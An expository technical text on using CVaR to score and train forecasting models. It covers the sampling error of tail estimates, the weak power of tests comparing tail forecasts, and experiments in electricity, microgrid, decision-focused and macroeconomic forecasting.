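The CVaR of 200 forecasts at the 95% level is the average of the ten largest errors. In general, the CVaR of $n$ forecasts at level $\alpha$ averages about $n(1-\alpha)$ errors, a number Mansouri calls the effective tail sample size. If one of those ten errors had been 100 larger, the CVaR would be 10 higher and the MAE only 0.5 higher. Chance therefore affects the CVaR more than the MAE, by an amount that depends on the shape of the tail.

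### The standard error of CVaR

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the value that an endless record would give. For the MAE, it is the standard deviation of the absolute errors divided by $\sqrt n$. For CVaR, it is the square root of a variance that Manistre and Hancock (2008), in *Summary of “Variance of the CTE Estimator”*, give for large samples:

$$\text{Var}\big(\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_\alpha\big)\approx\frac{\text{Var}(L\mid L>\text{VaR}_\alpha)+\alpha\,(\text{CVaR}_\alpha-\text{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{n(1-\alpha)}.$$

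The first term is the variance of the losses within the tail, as in any average of $n(1-\alpha)$ cases. The second arises because we must also estimate the VaR, the loss at which the tail starts, from the record.

Suppose 200 errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the 95% level, the VaR of the absolute errors is 1.96, the CVaR is 2.34 and the variance within the tail is 0.117. The gap between the CVaR and the VaR is 0.38, so the numerator is 0.117 + 0.95 × 0.38² = 0.25. Dividing by 10, the number of errors in the tail, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.16, or 7% of the CVaR. The MAE's standard error is 5% of the MAE.

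Now suppose that the absolute errors follow a Pareto law of index 3, under which the chance of a miss larger than $x$ is $x^{-3}$ for $x\ge1$. Doubling $x$ divides this chance by eight, whereas under a normal distribution the chance of a large miss falls much faster. The VaR is 2.71, the CVaR 4.07 and the variance within the tail 5.53. The standard error of the CVaR estimate is 0.85, or 21% of the CVaR, while that of the MAE estimate is 4% of the MAE.

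| Level | Cases in the tail, of 200 | Relative standard error, normal errors | Relative standard error, Pareto errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (MAE) | 200 | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 100 | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 40 | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| 90% | 20 | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| 95% | 10 | 6.8% | 21.0% |

With 200 forecasts, the CVaR at 95% is the average of the ten largest errors. If errors are normal, those ten are similar in size, so they measure the CVaR nearly as precisely as all 200 forecasts measure the MAE. If errors are Pareto, it would take about 5,300 forecasts to measure the CVaR as precisely as 200 measure the MAE.

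Comparing two forecasters takes more data still. Suppose one forecaster's errors are 10% larger than the other's, both sets of errors follow the Pareto law, and the two records are independent. An analyst then needs about 520 forecasts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level when comparing MAEs, and about 14,000 from each when comparing CVaRs at 95%.

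An index of 3 is heavy but plausible. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, inferred an index of about 4 for daily returns on US stocks, which would make the relative standard error 14% instead of 21%. They also show that at an index of 3, CVaR has four times the relative variance of VaR at the same level, so VaR is easier to estimate, although it is less informative.

The formula understates the error for short records. Danielsson and Zhou drew ten million samples of 300 losses from a heavy-tailed distribution and estimated the CVaR of each at the 97.5% level, which uses only the seven or eight largest losses. For a tail of index 3, the formula gives a relative standard error of 24%, but the simulation gave 27%. The errors were also lopsided, with 99% of the estimates between 0.60 and 2.14 times the true value. With ten years of daily data, the range was 0.82 to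 1.31. They conclude that the large-sample theory becomes accurate only with about half a century of daily data.

### Errors that share a cause

All these figures assume independent errors. If someone forecasts the total rainfall of the next ten days every day, one unexpected storm will affect ten consecutive errors. Danielsson and Zhou prove that when independent heavy-tailed daily values are added up over overlapping periods of $H$ days, the variance of the estimated CVaR is $H$ times as large. For the rainfall forecaster, ten tail cases out of 200 then provide about as much information as one independent case.

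Crises vary in length, so no such simple factor applies to them. If a forecaster's ten worst misses all fall in the same fortnight, they show how the forecaster handled one crisis but give very little evidence of how the forecaster would handle the next.

### Downward bias and very heavy tails

The CVaR of a short record is also too low on average. The minimisation formula would give the right answer on average if it used the true VaR, but it uses whichever threshold gives the lowest result for that record. Suppose a forecaster misses by 10 a tenth of the time and is otherwise exact, so the true CVaR at 90% is 10. Over 20 forecasts, the calculated CVaR averages 7.4, because a record with no misses or one miss gives less than 10 and no record can give more than 10. Over 200 forecasts, it averages 9.2.

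The bias in this example is unusually large. Manistre and Hancock report that in practice the bias is usually much smaller than the sampling error, so it is seldom the main reason to distrust a tail score. In Danielsson and Zhou's simulation of 300 losses, the average estimate was within 1% of the true value.

Very heavy tails are a more serious problem. *Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) states the two relevant limits, which are 1 and 2 in terms of the Pareto index. At an index of 1 or below, the mean is infinite, and so are the true MAE and the true CVaR at every level. A finite record still gives finite estimates, but they tend to grow as the record gets longer. Between 1 and 2, CVaR is finite but the variance is infinite, so the standard error formula doesn't apply. The estimate still converges, but slowly. At an index of 1.5, halving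 the typical error takes eight times as many forecasts instead of the usual four.

Statisticians have developed estimators that limit the influence of the largest values. The proofs in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) cap the losses at a chosen level and account for the probability of exceeding it. *Robust Nonparametric Methods for $\alpha$-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (2026) handles losses that are both heavy-tailed and clustered by averaging within blocks of the record and taking the median of those averages, so that one disastrous block can't dominate the result. This is a drawback when judging forecasters, because the disastrous block may be what the user wants to know about.

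### Picking a winner on a few bad days

Suppose 20 forecasters are equally good. Each misses by 1 on 99% of forecasts and by 50 on the other 1%, with all misses independent. The true CVaR at 95% is 10.8 for all of them. Over 200 forecasts, each has a 13% chance of never missing by 50, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 never does. The winner of a contest scored by CVaR will therefore probably have a CVaR of 1, less than a tenth of the true value. That forecaster's MAE will also be 1, which is about two thirds of the true value of 1.49.

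Mansouri shows how the problem grows with the number of candidates. For losses with a known maximum, the error in choosing among $M$ candidates by CVaR is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M)}{n(1-\alpha)}}$$

times that maximum. Going from 2 candidates to 100 therefore calls for about 3.8 times as many tail cases to keep the same guarantee. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), which is about selecting investment strategies, reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the effective sample by the square of the ratio between CVaR's standard error and the mean's. With normal errors and a level of 95%, that ratio is 3.7, so 200 forecasts count as about 14. The gap in CVaR between good and bad forecasters may be wider than the gap in MAE, which recovers some of the loss.

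### What tests of tail forecasts can detect

Most of the evidence on statistical tests comes from finance and concerns forecasts *of* VaR and CVaR, so it doesn't directly measure the power of tests that compare the CVaR of two forecasters' errors. The usual tool is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. A result far enough from zero counts as evidence that one forecaster is better.

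Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, simulated 50,000 sets of heavy-tailed returns. One forecaster knew the true distribution and the other wrongly assumed a normal one. Bauer scored their VaR and CVaR forecasts jointly and recorded how often the test declared the right winner and, in brackets, the wrong one:

| Level | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
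| 99% | 0.5% (8.6%) | 2.2% (4.3%) | 8.3% (1.1%) | 36.1% (0.1%) |
| 97.5% | 0.4% (10.4%) | 1.4% (4.3%) | 5.7% (1.6%) | 23.0% (0.2%) |
| 95% | 13.9% (0.1%) | 21.2% (0.0%) | 38.3% (0.0%) | 77.5% (0.0%) |
| 90% | 18.6% (0.1%) | 27.1% (0.0%) | 43.9% (0.0%) | 78.8% (0.0%) |

With a year of data at the 97.5% level, a significant result was far more likely to be wrong than right. Even with ten years of data, the test identified the better forecaster less than a quarter of the time.

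One of Bauer's examples helps explain why the test can favor the wrong model. On a portfolio of $1 million, the true VaR at 99% is $26,147, and the normal model's forecast is $22,995. Under the quantile loss, the normal model scores about $32 better than the true VaR on each day when the loss is below both forecasts, and about $3,120 worse on a day when the loss exceeds both. In a year with few such large losses, the normal model has a small but consistent advantage, which counts as strong evidence in the test.

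Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves that this is a general problem. The difference between two forecasters' scores is known in advance except on days when the outcome goes beyond either forecast, so the effective sample size is the number of those days. A 250-day window at the 97.5% level contains about six. When there are few such days, the test favours the less cautious forecaster regardless of which is better. Across seven stock indices, the ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model and 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one. Coelho also shows that, without an assumption about how large losses can get, no test can establish that a less cautious CVaR forecast is better.

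Bauer also cites more encouraging simulations by Deng and Qiu (2021), in which a one-tailed version of the test seldom picked the wrong forecaster. But choosing the best model is harder with more candidates. Bauer tried the model confidence set, a procedure that discards the worst model, tests the rest and repeats until no significant differences remain. With five models and up to ten years of daily data, it couldn't isolate the best one. At the 99% level, with very heavy-tailed returns and 500 days of VaR forecasts, it discarded the true model 15% of the time and a version that wrongly assumed normal shocks only 2.6% of the time.

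The same mechanism applies to a forecaster's own errors, although these studies didn't test them. A forecaster prone to rare, disastrous errors can score slightly better than a cautious rival on every ordinary day, and will appear to be the better forecaster until one of those errors occurs.

### Resampling both forecasters together

A bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new records from the old one. To compare two forecasters whose errors cluster, an analyst can do it this way:

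1. Cut the record into blocks of consecutive dates, each long enough to contain a whole crisis.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new record is as long as the old one. Take both forecasters' errors for the same dates.
3. Calculate the difference between the two CVaRs.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is an approximate confidence interval.

Scoring both forecasters on the same dates reduces the number of forecasts needed, because the errors from a storm that both predict badly largely cancel when their scores are compared. If their estimated CVaRs have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference is a fifth of what it would be for independent records, and the 14,000 forecasts needed in the Pareto example fall to about 2,800.

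With long blocks, though, a short record contains only a few. Danielsson and Zhou used 200-day blocks for stock returns, so their shortest records, of 600 days, had only three. Resampling also can't add a disaster that the record doesn't contain. The lucky contest winner always missed by 1, so every resampled CVaR is also 1 and the interval has zero width.

Researchers disagree about how well the bootstrap corrects tests of VaR and CVaR forecasts. Bauer warns against using bootstrapped critical values at the highest levels with records of up to two years, because many short samples don't represent the process that produced them. Coelho found that a "bootstrap-t", which resamples the whole test statistic and so allows for its lopsided distribution, largely controlled the error rate.

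### Fitting a curve to the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate tail levels that the record barely reaches. It shows that beyond a high threshold, many distributions have tails of a few standard shapes. Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, describes the approach as starting from a less extreme level, where there is enough data, and extrapolating. For a power-law tail of index $a$, a result of Danielsson and Zhou gives the CVaR at a high level β from the VaR at a lower level α:

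$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}\approx\frac{a}{a-1}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}\right)^{1/a}\text{VaR}_{\alpha}.$$

With 200 forecasts, two errors lie beyond the 99% level and 20 lie beyond the 90% level. If the tail follows a power law with index 3, the CVaR at 99% is 1.5 × 10^(1/3), or about 3.2, times the VaR at 90%.

The answer, however, depends heavily on the index. Twenty cases typically narrow the index only to between about 2.5 and 4, and the multiplier is 4.2 at the lower value and 2.4 at the higher. A lower threshold supplies more cases, but the theoretical shape fits them less well, which biases the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) corrects for this bias and derives the variance of the corrected estimate.

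Shenoy and Gorinevsky (2014) applied the method to forecast errors in *Risk Adjusted Forecasting of Electric Power Load*. They used 38,070 hours of data to forecast a US utility's hourly demand from temperature, the calendar and the previous day's demand. Demand averaged 1.6 gigawatts (GW). They then calculated the margin of spare power the utility should schedule so that demand exceeds the forecast plus the margin only once a year. A normal distribution for the errors gave a margin of 0.39 GW. A long-tailed model, fitted to the errors more than four standard deviations above the forecast, gave 0.58 GW, about 50% more.

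The long-tailed curve fitted the largest errors much better than the normal one, so the normal margin was clearly too small, but the size of the shortfall is less certain. Shenoy and Gorinevsky say that demand would exceed the normal margin about 16 times a year under the long-tailed model, but their published parameters imply about 5. The same parameters imply that the tail was fitted to only 15 of the 38,070 hours. Even if those hours were independent, the tail's fitted decay rate would have a relative standard error of about 26%, and several of them may belong to the same spell of weather. The study also assumed accurate temperature forecasts, whereas a real utility has to allow for errors in those forecasts.

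### Lower levels and whole curves

The easiest remedy is to choose a lower level. With 200 Pareto errors, lowering it from 95% to 80% cuts the relative standard error from 21% to 10%. But the score then averages the worst fifth of the errors instead of the worst twentieth, and the user may be able to tolerate many of those.

Plotting CVaR against the level avoids having to choose a single level. A bootstrap band around the curve generally widens to the right, as fewer cases remain in the tail. Readers can see where two forecasters change places and whether the data support the ranking there. However, the plot often shows no overall winner, and anyone who searches it for a level at which a favourite comes first is again picking a winner by chance. Forecaster A's curve crosses B's and C's only because of the single miss of 15. Without that miss, A's curve would be flat at 1 and A would rank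 first at every level.

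## Experiments that train models on their worst errors

Training a model means choosing among a vast number of possible parameter settings by their scores on past data, so the risk of basing the choice on a few bad days is greater than in a contest among 20 forecasters. Researchers have tested whether training on the tail helps anyway. The cleanest test fits the same model to the same data twice, once to minimize the average loss and once to minimize the tail loss, and compares the two versions on new data.

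If fitting a model to the average loss reaches its optimum, tail training can't lower the average loss on the training data any further. If tail training lowers the average loss on new data, the ordinary version must have overfitted, stopped short of its optimum or been fitted to a slightly different objective, and another remedy might have worked just as well.

### The training step

Most models learn by gradient descent, which means calculating the loss on some cases and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. To train on CVaR, researchers treat the threshold $c$ in Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula as one more parameter to learn. Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, give a simple version. They minimise the average of the $k$ largest of $n$ losses, which is the CVaR with a tail share of $k/n$. Each step goes like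 this:

1. Draw a training case at random and calculate its loss.
2. If the loss is above $c$, adjust the model to reduce it, and raise $c$ by the step size times $1-k/n$.
3. If the loss is not above $c$, don't adjust the model to this case, and lower $c$ by the step size times $k/n$.

With a tail share of 10% and a step size of 0.1, $c$ rises by 0.09 after a loss above it and falls by 0.01 after any other loss. These movements balance when one loss in ten is above $c$, so $c$ settles near the VaR at 90%.

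The model then learns directly from only a tenth of the data, and reducing a loss that is already below $c$ has no benefit. Löhr and colleagues give an example with the logarithmic score and a threshold of 0.5. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, the model does best by reporting 61%, the lowest probability that keeps the loss within 0.5 if the event happens.

### Early results on top-k losses and classifiers

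Fan and colleagues fitted linear models to eight classification datasets and four regression datasets. They trained each model on the average loss, the single largest loss and the $k$ largest losses, using validation data to choose $k$, and repeated this on ten random splits. The table gives the test RMSE of the regression models trained on squared error, with outcomes scaled to between 0 and 1.

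| Dataset | Average loss | $k$ largest losses | Largest loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinc | 0.1147 | 0.1139 | 0.2790 |
| Housing | 0.1065 | 0.1050 | 0.1531 |
| Abalone | 0.0800 | 0.0797 | 0.1544 |
| Cpusmall | 0.1001 | 0.0998 | 0.2895 |

Training on the $k$ largest losses lowered the RMSE by between 0.3% and 1.4%, much less than the RMSE varied between splits. Training on the largest loss alone raised the RMSE by between 44% and 189%. Setting $k=n$ gives the ordinary average, so average training remained available whenever emphasising the tail didn't help. The experiment therefore shows that a carefully chosen tail share need not harm average accuracy. Fan and colleagues scored the regressions only by averages, so their results don't show whether the worst errors shrank.

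The gains in classification were larger. The error rate of a logistic regression fell from 20.5% to 16.8% on the Monk dataset, but didn't change on Spambase. Fan and colleagues explain the gains by how the usual training losses treat correct answers, which has little to do with rare disasters. These losses penalize even a correct answer if the model was not confident enough. Subtracting a threshold removes much of that penalty, which brings the training loss closer to a simple count of wrong answers.

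They also prove that the tail share can be too small. If even the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, training on less than the worst 10% of cases can lead to wrong answers no matter how much data there is. With the hinge loss, a common choice for classifiers, a share above 20% prevents this.

When forecasts are scored only as right or wrong, two classifiers with different error rates can have the same CVaR, but the one with the lower error rate never has the higher CVaR. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the classifier with the lowest error rate also has the lowest CVaR, so training on CVaR gains nothing for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input. The paper also describes a known problem with very flexible models. A neural network that classifies every training case correctly has an average loss and a CVaR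 of zero, which leaves no errors for CVaR training to reduce.

Zhai and colleagues got round the first problem by choosing at random among several classifiers. Suppose that five classifiers are each right 90% of the time, and that at least four of the five are right on every case. Picking one at random gives at most a 20% chance of error on any case, so the CVaR of these chances at the 90% level is 0.2, whereas each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1. The average accuracy is still 90%, so about a tenth of the answers given are wrong and the CVaR of the realised losses is still about 1. The random choice doesn't reduce the number of errors, but it spreads the risk of error more evenly over the cases, which matters if the cases are people.

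### Price spikes beyond the training data

For numerical forecasts the losses vary in size, so tail training can make a difference. But CVaR only reweights the cases on record, and the next price spike may be higher than any of them. Al Taha and Bitar (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Risk-Sensitive Estimation via Conditional Value-at-Risk*, therefore consider every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance $r$ of the training data. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so the set includes distributions with higher spikes than any on record. They fit the model with the lowest worst-case CVaR of squared error across these distributions. At $r=0$ the method is ordinary CVaR training.

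Al Taha and Bitar tested their method on PJM, a US electricity market. A linear model predicted the next day's 24 hourly prices from 24 hourly demand forecasts and their squares. They trained it on May and June 2013 and tested it on July, which they chose because its price spikes exceeded those in the training data. The baseline was the same model with the same allowance $r$, trained to minimize mean squared error instead of CVaR at the 99% level. The CVaR version had the lower tail error at every $r$ from 0.00001 to 100,000, and a moderate allowance improved both versions.

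The tail gain held on new and harder data, but the evidence for it comes from a single day. Each day yields one loss, the sum of its 24 squared errors, so with 31 test days the CVaR at 99% is the loss on the worst day. The training tail is also less than one day, since it is 1% of 61 days. Al Taha and Bitar report a "modest loss in accuracy" on ordinary days but give no figure, so readers can't calculate how much average accuracy the model loses for its gain in the tail. They also didn't test any decision that depends on the forecasts. The allowance may help partly by reducing overfitting, since the model estimates 49 coefficients for each hour from only 61 days.

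Löhr and colleagues also address this problem, with a credal method that guards against every distribution that is plausible given the data. They trained a classifier on medical images, tested it on images corrupted to five degrees of severity, and used two established methods of CVaR training as baselines. The credal method's CVaR was as low as the baselines' or lower at every severity, whether the tail was the worst 1%, 5% or 20% of cases. Its average loss was slightly worse than the baselines' on mildly corrupted images and better on badly corrupted ones.

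A simulated driving task in the same paper shows how ordinary CVaR training fails. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash on about 27% of drives, while a longer route is safe. If its data contain no crashes, an agent that minimises CVaR using estimated crash rates puts the risk at zero and takes the short route. If the three cells are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about one time in ten, and five observations of a cell will include no crash 59% of the time. The credal agent treats a rarely observed cell as possibly dangerous, and it never crashed. It lost time by taking the longer route, which has a worse average result than the short one.

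### Forecasting demand for a microgrid

*CVaR-Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, by Tingwei Cao and Yan Xu, studies both demand forecasts and the decisions based on them in a microgrid, a small local network with its own generators and storage. This one has wind turbines, solar panels and a battery. The model trains on the previous 14 days and forecasts quantiles of demand for the next 24 hours in 15-minute steps. A scheduling program then plans battery use and power purchases to keep costs down under the worst demand within the 90% forecast interval.

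The baseline and the new version used the same neural network, and both were trained on the cost of the resulting schedules. The new version moved half of the weight from the average quantile loss to its CVaR at the 95% level. The table compares the two versions and gives costs for the smaller of two simulated networks.

| Measure | Baseline | With CVaR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, typical day (kW) | 281.6 | 267.3 | −5.1% |
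| RMSE, extreme day (kW) | 398.7 | 378.7 | −5.0% |
| CRPS, typical day (kW) | 166.9 | 158.4 | −5.1% |
| CRPS, extreme day (kW) | 238.9 | 226.8 | −5.1% |
| Average daily cost, all test days | $3,806 | $3,697 | −2.8% |
| CVaR of cost at 90%, all test days | $4,036 | $3,904 | −3.3% |

On the larger network, the average cost fell by 2.5% and the CVaR of the cost fell by 2.8%. The decisions improved along with the forecasts, at least in simulations where wind and solar output were known in advance.

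Everything improved, by nearly the same percentage on typical days as on extreme ones, so there is no trade-off here between average and tail performance. The average saving was $107 on typical days and $115 on extreme ones. Such even gains suggest that the baseline had room to improve everywhere, which would not be surprising with 14 days of training data. If the CVaR term worked mainly by correcting the worst errors, the gains should be concentrated on the extreme days.

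The CVaR version also produced wider intervals. Its 90% intervals contained the actual demand 100% of the time on the typical day and 99% on the extreme day, compared with 95% and 94% for the baseline. A wider interval makes the scheduler prepare for more demand, and an operator could get one from the baseline by asking for a 98% interval. Cao and Xu point out that the CRPS and RMSE improved too, so wider intervals can't fully explain the savings. But they didn't test the baseline with wider intervals, so it is unknown how much the CVaR term itself contributed.

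### Training on the cost of bad decisions

*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) trains models on the CVaR of regret instead of forecast error. Regret is how much worse the decision based on the forecast turns out than the best decision with hindsight. A large forecast error that leaves the decision unchanged adds no regret, so this method avoids one objection to tail scores based on the size of the error.

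Regret is hard to train on because small changes in a forecast usually leave the decision unchanged, so the regret doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Mandi and colleagues therefore use SPO+, an existing substitute loss that is never smaller than the regret and responds to small changes in the forecast. They also replace the sharp cut-off at the threshold with gradual weights. At one of their settings, a loss 20% above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88 and a loss 20% below it gets 0.12, so the model still learns from ordinary cases. They recalculate the threshold for each batch of 32 to 128 cases.

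They tested the method on three planning problems: finding the shortest path through a grid, packing the most valuable items within a weight limit (the "knapsack" problem), and choosing a portfolio. They trained each model on 800 simulated cases, used 200 more to choose its settings, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. All options carry similar risks in the "standard" data, while the "uneven" data includes some options that are better on average but occasionally disastrous. The table gives the CVaR of regret at 90% on the new cases, averaged over five repetitions.

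| Problem | Trained on squared error | Trained on average SPO+ loss | Trained on tail SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Knapsack, standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Shortest path, uneven | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack, uneven | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio, uneven | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

On the standard data, tail training made no difference. On the uneven data, it cut tail regret by 54% for the shortest path and 61% for the knapsack compared with training on the average SPO+ loss, the largest tail gains in any of these experiments. But plain squared error, which ignores the decision, did almost as well on the shortest path, where the gap of 0.29 between it and tail training is smaller than the variation between repetitions. Much of the improvement on the shortest path came from avoiding the extra tail regret that training on the average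 SPO+ loss had caused.

The gains held on new cases, but these came from the same simulation as the training cases, which made the test easier than Al Taha and Bitar's. In the shortest-path data, the risky segments turned bad a fifth of the time, so each model's 800 training cases included about 160 bad ones.

Mandi and colleagues designed the uneven data to make CVaR and average regret conflict, but they report only the CVaR. The design gives some idea of how much the average result could worsen. A risky segment costs a tenth of its usual amount 80% of the time and three times its usual amount otherwise, so its average cost is 68% of the usual amount. A model that learns to avoid such segments gives up an average saving of 32% on each one.

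A fourth problem involved scheduling ten tasks around forecast electricity prices. Tail training lowered the CVaR of regret by 1.3% compared with average SPO+ training, and by 4.6% when the researchers added artificial heavy tails to the price data.

Low tail regret is also a questionable aim, as one of Mandi and colleagues' own examples shows. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 40 minutes nine days in ten and 5 minutes on the tenth, when a fast tunnel is open. Someone who takes A regrets 25 minutes on tunnel days, while someone who takes B regrets 10 minutes on all other days. The CVaR of regret at 90% is therefore 25 minutes for A and 10 for B, so a commuter who minimises tail regret would choose B. Yet B takes 36.5 minutes on average, and the CVaR of its travel time is 40 minutes, compared with 30 for A on both measures.

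### Training for profit

If two versions of a model have the same tail risk, the difference in their average results shows the benefit of the training. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) made this comparison for decisions based on price forecasts. The simplest approach adjusts the decisions of a finished forecasting model until their CVaR meets a limit. Fine-tuning the model for profit before making this adjustment brought no improvement. Fine-tuning it with the CVaR limit built into the training raised average profit by 7.2% to 22.6% over the simplest approach, across three limits and three tail levels. All the versions met their limits on test data.

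This is good evidence that the decisions improved, not only a metric. However, the model in that experiment was still trained to maximize average profit within the limit, rather than to make its tail as small as possible.

Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, compared the two standard averages as training losses by how much money the resulting forecasts earned. They fitted the same regressions to German electricity prices with several losses, though not CVaR, and used the forecasts to run a simulated battery from 2021 to 2024. The battery buys power in one hour and sells it in a later one, at most once a day, and only if the forecast price gap exceeds a set threshold. Each cycle of charging and discharging costs about €100 in wear.

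Models trained on squared error outperformed those trained on absolute error in 2021 and 2022 but did worse in 2023 and 2024. In 2022, when the energy crisis made prices most volatile, a squared-error model had the highest total profit. These results fit the idea that giving large errors more weight increases profit when large price movements are common, but four years are too few to establish it.

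Two losses that reflect how the trader uses the forecast gave the most consistent results, judged by profit per trade and by profit relative to its variability. One was the quantile loss for low quantiles, which produces cautious forecasts of the price gap, so the battery trades only when a large gap is very likely. The other was a "directional" loss that Serafin and Weron designed. It adds a heavy penalty to the absolute error when the forecast gets the sign of the gap wrong. If the true gap is 2, forecasts of 6 and −2 are both wrong by 4, but the directional loss is 4 for the first and 16 for the second, because the second would reverse a profitable trade.

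Profit per trade can mislead as well. In 2021 some models beat a perfect forecast on this measure because the trading threshold was lower than the cost of a cycle. With a threshold of €50, a perfect forecast of a €55 gap triggers a trade that loses €45, while a model that wrongly forecasts €49 makes no trade. Serafin and Weron recommend including the battery's costs whenever comparing forecasts by profit, since leaving them out can change which model looks best.

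## Economic and electricity forecasts judged by risk as well as by average

Anyone with a record of past forecasts can rescore them by another measure and see whether a different forecaster ranks first. Economists and electricity researchers have done this, but seldom with CVaR. They have mostly used ratios borrowed from investment or calculated how much money a user of each forecast would have made.

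In *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, the economist Philippe Goulet Coulombe judged forecasts of US GDP growth, unemployment, inflation and housing starts from 2007 onwards. He compared statistical and machine-learning models, the median forecast of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and TabPFN, a foundation model trained entirely on synthetic data tables.

### Gains over a benchmark, treated as returns

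For each quarter, Goulet Coulombe subtracts the model's squared error from that of a simple benchmark, which predicts each series from its own last four values. He treats the difference, $r_t$, as the return on switching from the benchmark to the model. The Sortino ratio, which investors use to judge funds, divides the average return $\bar r$ over $T$ quarters by the typical size of the shortfalls:

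$$\text{Sortino}=\frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min(r_t,0)^2}}.$$

Only the quarters in which the model does worse than the benchmark add to the sum in the denominator.

Forecasters A and B illustrate the ratio when C, who always misses by 4, is the benchmark and gains are measured in absolute rather than squared error. A gains 3 on nineteen forecasts and loses 11 on the twentieth, for an average gain of 2.3. The denominator is √(121/20) = 2.46, so A's ratio is 0.94. B gains 2 every time, which is a lower average than A's, but it never does worse than the benchmark, so its denominator is zero and its ratio is infinite.

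This differs from comparing the CVaR of their errors. If a model and the benchmark both miss by 15, that forecast adds nothing to the shortfalls, though it may well belong to the tail that CVaR averages. The Sortino ratio also has no tail level, and a model can make up for larger shortfalls with larger gains elsewhere. One advantage over CVaR is that adding easy questions can't change the ranking, because forecasts on which every model ties with the benchmark reduce all positive ratios by the same factor.

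### Similar averages, different shortfalls

The main results cover the 51 quarters from spring 2007 to the end of 2019. In the table, gains and shortfalls are percentages of the benchmark's mean squared error. The typical shortfall is the average gain divided by the ratio. Kernel ridge regression can fit curves and penalises complicated ones, and a random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees.

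| Forecast | Forecaster | Average gain | Typical shortfall | Sortino ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, one quarter ahead | Kernel ridge regression | 29% | 10% | 2.85 |
| | Neural network | 21% | 19% | 1.09 |
| | TabPFN | 20% | 17% | 1.18 |
| | Professional forecasters | 19% | 11% | 1.80 |
| Unemployment, four quarters ahead | TabPFN | 48% | 8% | 6.14 |
| | Random forest | 20% | 4% | 4.82 |
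| | Neural network | 18% | 35% | 0.51 |
| | Professional forecasters | 16% | 7% | 2.16 |

For GDP growth, the neural network had a slightly higher average gain than the professionals, but its shortfalls were nearly twice as large. Kernel ridge regression had both the highest average gain and the highest ratio, so a user who chose it for reliability did not have to accept a lower average gain. For unemployment, the random forest and the neural network had similar average gains, but the network's shortfalls were more than eight times as large.

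Squared errors alone did not separate the models in these two pairs, but the MAE would have led to the same choices as the ratio. For GDP growth, the professionals' MAE was 7% below the benchmark's and the neural network's was 4% below. For unemployment, the random forest's was 19% below and the network's 10%. The best model for GDP growth also depends on the loss. Under absolute error, an ordinary ridge regression, which fits straight lines, had the highest average gain (12%) and the highest ratio (1.25).

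Two forecasters with nearly the same MAE and mean squared error can have very different ratios. For housing starts one quarter ahead, from 2021 onwards, the professionals and a model combining decision trees with linear corrections both had an MAE 18% below the benchmark's, and their mean squared errors were 30% and 31% lower, respectively. The professionals' ratio was 2.13 and the model's was 0.95, but the comparison rests on only 17 quarters.

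Goulet Coulombe concludes that the professionals are hard to beat because their survey "rarely fails badly". That is true relative to the benchmark in the period before the pandemic, but their forecasts of GDP growth didn't necessarily have a lower CVaR of errors than the neural network's. The neural network had the lower RMSE, so it must also have had the lower CVaR at some tail level.

The sample has only 51 quarters, including one severe recession, so a few quarters can determine the size of the shortfalls. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the ratios. None of the four GDP growth forecasters in the table had an average gain over the benchmark that was statistically significant at the 5% level. The professionals' advantage was more consistent at longer horizons, where they had the highest ratio at both two quarters (1.46) and four quarters (1.97).

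A model that is usually mediocre can still be worth keeping if it is occasionally the only one to forecast well. Goulet Coulombe measures this with an "Edge Ratio". He adds up the amounts by which a model beat its best rival when it came first, divides by the total amount by which it trailed the best model at other times, and multiplies by the number of rivals. For GDP growth one quarter ahead, LightGBM had an average gain of −5% but the highest Edge Ratio, 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the professionals. LightGBM is therefore a poor choice for someone who can use only one forecast, but it might be useful to someone who combines several. Like minimax regret, the Edge Ratio depends on which models are compared.

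### Leaving out 2020

Goulet Coulombe excluded 2020 so that the pandemic would not distort the results. When losses are squared, small differences between models in a quarter that nobody could have predicted would otherwise decide the ranking. For example, if the benchmark misses by 30 points and a model by 31, the model's squared error is larger by 31² − 30² = 61. That is more than the 49 it would lose by missing by 7 points when the benchmark is exactly right. But the exclusion also removes what were probably the largest errors, which a user who fears disasters would want to know about. The results therefore apply to ordinary recessions and recoveries.

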